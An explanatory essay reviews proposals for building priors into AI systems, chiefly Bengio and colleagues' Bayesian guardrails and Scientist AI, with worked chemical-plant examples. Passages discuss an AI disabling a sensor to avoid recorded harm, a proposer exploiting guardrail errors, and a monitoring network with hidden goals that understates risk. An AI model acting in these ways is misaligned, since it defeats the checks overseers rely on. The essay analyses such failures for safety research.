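*Embedding Ethical Priors into AI Systems*, an essay posted online, proposes that developers first consult ethicists, lawyers and the public, agree on principles and express them as probabilities. To express respect for autonomy, the essay suggests a probability of 0.1 that an action is allowed if it restricts someone's autonomy. The developers would then generate synthetic data from these probabilities, train a network on it, and continue training on real data so that the prior "gets updated".

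The essay's example is a medical diagnosis network based on the principle that missing a life-threatening illness is worse than a false alarm. The prior gives a serious diagnosis a probability of 0.8. The developers generate random symptoms, label 80% of the imaginary patients as seriously ill, and train the network on them for 50 passes, then on real records for 100 passes. If the network still misses too many serious cases, they strengthen the prior and train again.

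The strength of this prior depends on the number of generated examples as well as the 0.8 probability. In the hospital task, suppose 5% of 10,000 real patients and 80% of the imaginary patients are seriously ill, and the network simply learns the overall share. With 100 imaginary patients, it would learn a share of 5.7%, and with 10,000 it would learn 42.5%. The essay does not specify how many examples to generate.

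The prior also expresses the harm of missing a serious illness as a belief about how common serious illness is. Nobody thinks 80% of patients are seriously ill, and a network that learned this would give doctors false probabilities. If missing a serious illness is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital can keep accurate probabilities and raise the alarm whenever the chance of serious illness exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%.

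One reader objected that the essay's methods for obtaining the prior are existing training methods, such as learning from examples and human feedback. Calling the result a prior adds technical difficulty without a stated benefit. The reader also pointed out that a prior over models must assign probabilities to models, whereas the essay's scores for respect or harm rate situations. A second commenter argued that turning ethics into numbers is the whole problem, and that consulting experts will not help until someone works out how the system should update its ethical views. The essay's author replied that consulting experts is still valuable and that an approximation of human ethics is better than none. That may be true, but it supports consulting experts rather than using a prior, since experts could equally well help to write training examples or a penalty.

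The first reader also doubted that ethical training would work if it came before the rest of a model's training. This now looks too pessimistic, because in later experiments documents added during pretraining did change behaviour after fine-tuning. Those experiments don't resolve the main objection, though, because their methods are also ordinary training on text, and the results would be the same if nobody used the word "prior".

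### Christiano's case for a better prior

The same reader thought that learning a prior could be worthwhile where people cannot give reliable feedback, an idea that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has developed. Every learning method favours some explanations over others before it sees data, so every neural network has a prior in this sense. Two sufficiently broad priors lead to the same predictions given unlimited data, but their predictions can differ when data is limited. Christiano argues that a network's prior is worse than a person's because it leaves out much of what people know about logic and causes.

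Christiano sees two dangers in this. First, training favours networks that predict what people can check, such as which answer a reviewer will approve, but people's goals often depend on things they cannot check. Second, because the network's prior is poor, training may produce a network that contains a better reasoner with its own prior and goals. This reasoner could predict the training data very well and then behave unexpectedly in new situations. He is unsure how serious these problems are in practice.

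His proposal is to search for a text Z that describes background facts and rules of reasoning. The best text maximises

log p(Z) + Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z)

The first term is a person's judgement of how plausible the text is. Each term in the sum is a person's prediction for one example, assuming the text is true. Nobody could make all these judgements for a huge dataset, so networks learn to imitate human judgements. People then use the best-scoring text to make predictions in new situations, and another network learns to imitate them.

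For example, suppose a car's records come from a city where it rains mostly at night. An engineer assigns a probability of 0.9 to a text stating that grip depends on how wet the road is, and 0.1 to a text stating that it depends on the time of day. If each of 40 records is 1.05 times as probable under the second text, the first still has a posterior probability of 0.56, so the car would brake correctly in a city where it rains in the afternoon. A network without the engineer's prior might have learned to rely on the time of day instead.

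Here an expert states an actual probability about sentences, which are much easier to judge than weights. But the search keeps only the most probable text, so its result is a MAP estimate. In the example, it would discard the 0.44 probability that the other text is right. People can also judge only fairly short texts. Christiano proposes having AI systems help them with longer ones, but the prior would then depend on how reliable that help is.

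## A Bayesian check on whether an action breaks a safety rule

Christiano's method keeps only the most probable description of the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) keep every plausible description and estimate how much harm an AI's proposed action would cause under each one. They want to use these estimates in a guardrail, a program that checks each action and blocks the dangerous ones.

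The prior here covers hypotheses about how the world works, and the safety rule defines harm, an event that an action may cause. When engineers wrote a rule into a soft prior, records of people breaking the rule weakened it. In this design, such records can change the estimated probability that an action causes harm, but they cannot make the harm acceptable.

### From hypotheses to a decision

The guardrail works in five steps:

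1. Before seeing data, it gives each hypothesis τ a prior probability P(τ).
2. It updates these on the data by Bayes' rule.
3. For a proposed action, it computes the probability of harm under each hypothesis.
4. It picks a cautious hypothesis, one that is plausible and also predicts a lot of harm.
5. It blocks the action if the probability of harm under that hypothesis exceeds a threshold.

Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee on which one unknown member has the correct theory. The others could outvote that member, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct member's. Since some theories are far-fetched, the guardrail also takes plausibility into account.

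Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant proposes to raise the pressure in a vessel, and harm means a leak.

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Probability of a leak | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vessel is sound | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The seals are worn | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.0032 |
| The relief valve is stuck | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 |

The products add up to 0.016, which is the average probability of a leak. A guardrail that used this average with a 5% threshold would allow the action. The simplest cautious rule picks the hypothesis with the largest product, here the stuck valve. Under that hypothesis the probability of a leak is 0.6, so the rule blocks the action.

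If the plant faced 1,000 such decisions and the probabilities were right, the cautious rule would prevent about 16 leaks and block about 984 harmless actions. The rule is worthwhile only if a leak is more than about 61 times as bad as blocking a harmless action. If so, the plant could instead keep using the average and lower its threshold to about 1.6%.

The argument for the cautious rule is that the average is correct only across many plants, but the operators have just one, and its valve is either stuck or not. They want a limit on the probability of a leak there. This guardrail takes the prior as given and is cautious in choosing among hypotheses, whereas conservative Bayesian inference is cautious about the prior itself.

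### Two theorems

The first theorem is for independent data. It assumes that the hypotheses can be listed one by one, that no two of them make identical predictions about the data, and that the true hypothesis τ* is on the list with a prior probability above zero. Then, with probability one, the posterior probability of τ* approaches 1. After some number of observations, the cautious hypothesis τ̃ also satisfies

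P(harm | x, τ*) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃)

where x is the situation and the proposed action. The proof is short. Once τ* has the highest posterior probability, any other hypothesis can match its product only by predicting at least as much harm.

The theorem does not say how many observations are enough, so an engineer cannot tell when the guarantee begins. Suppose the valve in the example really is stuck. The true hypothesis has a posterior of only 0.02, and the rule is cautious enough by luck. If that posterior were 0.005, the hypothesis's product would be 0.003, less than the 0.0032 for worn seals. The rule would then put the risk at 4% and allow an action with a 60% chance of causing a leak.

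Independence is also unrealistic, because an AI's actions affect what it observes next. With dependent data, the posterior of the true hypothesis may never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times its prior value. If the prior is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the posterior ever falls below 0.005. Bengio and colleagues explain this by treating one divided by the posterior as the price of a share. The price is not expected to rise, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, buying at the start and selling at that price would make a profit on average.

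The second theorem uses this fact. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total up to and including it. It then uses the highest probability of harm among those it kept. If

α < δ × P(τ*)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis is always among those kept, and the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate.

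| α | Hypotheses kept | Estimated probability of a leak | Decision at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Sound | 0.001 | allow |
| 0.05 | Sound, worn seals | 0.04 | allow |
| 0.01 | All three | 0.6 | block |

If the true hypothesis had a prior of 0.1 and the plant wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.005.

### When the truth has no prior probability, or very little

Both theorems fail if the true hypothesis has a prior of zero. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and software that considers only two biased ones. If the biased coins land heads 60% and 40% of the time, then after 10,000 flips the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which favours one hypothesis by a factor of 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. The software therefore assigns nearly all the probability to a false hypothesis, and with more flips it will repeatedly shift nearly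 all of it to the other and back.

One remedy is to include every hypothesis that a computer program can express. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (Bengio, 2024) suggests a prior proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. Shorter hypotheses then have higher prior probability, and every hypothesis of finite length has a nonzero probability.

However, that probability can be extremely small. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α must be smaller still. Someone could add a clause to the true hypothesis under which raising the pressure next Tuesday will cause a leak, and the new hypothesis would fit all the data so far. If the clause takes 200 bits, the new hypothesis is 2²⁰⁰ times less probable than the true one, but its probability is still far above α. The guardrail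 would have to keep it and block the action, along with any other action for which someone could write such a clause.

Bengio and colleagues list limiting this kind of overcaution as their first open problem. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions to the AI. An engineer could also choose a larger α, but the theorem would then guarantee nothing.

### A slot machine that explodes

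Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The player, an AI agent, could see each lever's ten yes-or-no features. A lever's average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list, and individual rewards varied around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent initially treated all 1,024 possible lists as equally probable and updated these probabilities after each pull. It tended to choose levers with high expected rewards, but the machine exploded if a single reward exceeded a limit. They set the limit at roughly the average reward of the best lever in a typical game. They ran 10,000 games of at most 25 pulls each.

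A guardrail with access to the hidden list almost eliminated explosions at low thresholds. At a threshold of 10% per pull, explosions were common, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk each lead to an explosion 93% of the time. Keeping the risk for the whole game below 5% would require a threshold of about 0.2% per pull.

The guardrail that used the average over hypotheses also prevented all explosions at low thresholds and allowed many at higher ones. The cautious rule from the first theorem blocked almost everything. The rule from the second theorem did the same when α was close to 0 and blocked very little when α was close to 1. At intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

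The true list had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only if α is below 0.00005, and it gives no guarantee if α is above about 0.001. In practice, the rule overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees. But with a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of exploding, which are the most important ones for a guardrail to catch. These results give engineers little reason to prefer the cautious rule to the average, at least when the prior is correct, as it was here.

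### What counts as harm

In the slot machine, harm has an exact definition. A rule such as "do not injure anyone" is less clear. Suppose that an action has a 40% chance of causing brief skin irritation and a 0.1% chance of causing a wound. The guardrail can treat the meaning of the rule as another unknown, with a probability for each interpretation:

| Interpretation of "injure" | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
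|---|---|---|
| Damage that needs treatment | 0.7 | 0.001 |
| Any physical discomfort | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The average is 0.12, but a cautious rule would use 0.4. Until the people in charge explain what they meant, the AI avoids actions that break the safety rule under at least one plausible reading.

Using a distribution over the rule's meanings partly removes the earlier advantage, because data can now weaken the rule. Suppose the AI learns from 40 records of workers who ignore skin irritation, each 1.1 times as probable under the first interpretation as under the second. The probability of the second interpretation falls from 0.3 to 0.009, and a guardrail with α = 0.01 would then exclude it. Excluding it is correct if the records are evidence of what the rule's authors meant, but not if they only reflect the workers' carelessness.

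Bengio and colleagues also consider faulty records. One hypothesis may predict when harm occurs, and another may predict when someone records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both hypotheses fit equally well, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If a sensor fails, the second hypothesis fits the data better, and under it an AI could avoid "harm" by disabling the sensor. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both hypotheses. If the first also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the AI's first attempt to tamper.

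They leave the specification of harm to later work because their theorems require only a yes-or-no event with a probability under each hypothesis. They consider it impractical for people to label enough examples to define harm, and Bengio adds that a network could too easily overfit those labels. He would have people describe the relevant harms in ordinary language, perhaps through a democratic process, and let the AI infer plausible interpretations of those descriptions from human culture as a whole.

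### Scientist AI

These ideas grew into a research programme called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals, and that favours simple theories consistent with the data. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build the system with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

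*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed design. It contains requirements, proofs and informal arguments, but no trained predictor. It states what the software that prepares the training text must achieve, but gives no algorithm for doing so. Researchers have tried some of the ingredients on a small scale, including Bayesian inference over small causal graphs. In a separate project, LawZero found that existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights could detect which sentence researchers had targeted when disturbing the models' internal values, but this does not test the guardrail.

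In the 2026 design, a hypothesis is a causal model written as a program. It covers statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and specifies how the truth of each statement depends on its causes. The training text separates facts from claims. If a website contains the claim that the Earth is flat, the data include as fact only that the claim appears there, and whether the Earth is flat remains an unknown with its own probability. This should let people ask what is probably true instead of what a person would probably say.

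Nobody can list all such models, so a neural network learns to estimate posterior probabilities directly. Researchers call this amortised inference, because most of the computation happens once, during training. A second network, the Explainer, can propose statements that might help to answer a question, such as "the relief valve is stuck" in the plant example. The first network would estimate a 2% chance that this is true, a 60% chance of a leak if it is, and a 0.42% chance of a leak if it is not. The weighted average is 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.0042, or about 1.6%, the same as before.

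The new guardrail uses this average instead of searching for a cautious hypothesis. It blocks an action that would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with not acting. If the chance of a leak is 0.1% at the current pressure, raising the pressure multiplies the odds by about 16, which increases the log-odds by 2.8. The comparison assumes that doing nothing is safe, which may be false in a chemical plant.

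### Why the choice of prior is a research problem

UK AISI lists priors for a Bayesian Scientist AI among its open problems. It asks which language the hypotheses should use and how to keep each hypothesis consistent with itself and with the others.

The language matters because it determines the length of every hypothesis. Suppose one language has a short expression for a stuck relief valve and another needs ten more bits to describe it. The length-based prior makes the hypothesis 1,024 times less probable in the second language. In the example, its posterior falls from 0.02 to 0.00002, and the average risk of a leak falls from 1.6% to 0.4%. As with the pump's failure rate, a technical choice that no expert made can determine whether the action goes ahead.

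Bengio expects human theories to have an advantage here, because a program can refer to a published theory instead of spelling it out. A reference to one of 100 million papers takes about 27 bits. Experts would therefore influence the prior through what they have written, without being asked for a probability. The calibration tests Cooke used on his panels would not apply to such a prior.

### Too many hypotheses to check

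Exact inference is impossible for any realistic set of hypotheses, because even 300 yes-or-no unknowns give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Bengio argues that a larger network with more training can approximate the posterior ever more closely without new data, and that safety therefore improves with computing power.

The network can also search for dangerous hypotheses more efficiently. In the plant example, sampling from the posterior would produce the stuck valve only once in 50 draws. If the network instead samples explanations given that a leak has happened, the stuck valve comes up about 75% of the time.

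Some training methods would make the search harder by concentrating on the best explanation. UK AISI therefore points to generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce each hypothesis with probability proportional to its score. But it says nobody knows an efficient way to measure how well they have learned these probabilities.

### Hypotheses that the network misses

Bengio regards missing hypotheses as the most serious error. Leaving out a true hypothesis can make the guardrail confidently wrong, while including a false one usually makes it too cautious. The network's samples are unlikely to reveal the omission. If the network gave the stuck valve a probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.02, there would be only a 1% chance of seeing that hypothesis in 1,000 samples.

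He proposes to search more widely during training and to make sure that the network considers every theory in the scientific literature. The network would then miss only theories that people have missed too. This would improve on a network that learns a single explanation, but it would offer little protection against a new kind of accident. It also would not help with local facts that appear in no publication, such as the state of one valve.

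Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. Such bounds might not need a hypothesis that describes the whole world correctly. The 2026 design still requires its set of hypotheses to include a completely correct model. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific theory.

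### A learned guardrail can be wrong

Even with the right hypotheses, the network's estimates may be inaccurate, and the AI that proposes actions might learn to exploit the errors. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that answers much more confident than the true posterior become rare as training continues. The proof assumes, but does not show, that real training makes the network converge to the posterior on typical questions. Their analysis also excludes attacks by an AI that looks for loopholes, which would produce atypical questions. They recommend safety margins and withholding an answer when the error may be large.

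Their main theorem concerns a network that has hidden goals and deliberately underestimates harm. They group networks by how well they fit the training objective. The probability that training produces a dangerous network is then at most

C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

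Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards the network for the effects of its answers. To show why R might be tiny, they describe a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to make 10,000 errors to cause a particular harm. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a single flaw, such as underestimating the effect of flattery, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one network in a thousand had that flaw, R would be at least 0.001. The theorem does not assume independence, and they call the calculation illustrative, but they cannot compute R or C for a real network.

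The theorem also does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It does not limit total risk either, so a series of actions that each fall below the threshold could still add up to a large risk, as in the slot machine example.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) nevertheless calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced AI systems. That claim is premature because the system has no published test results. The paper proposes a test in which researchers train many networks and search for dangerous ones among those that fit the objective equally well. Finding many dangerous networks would refute the claim that R is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.
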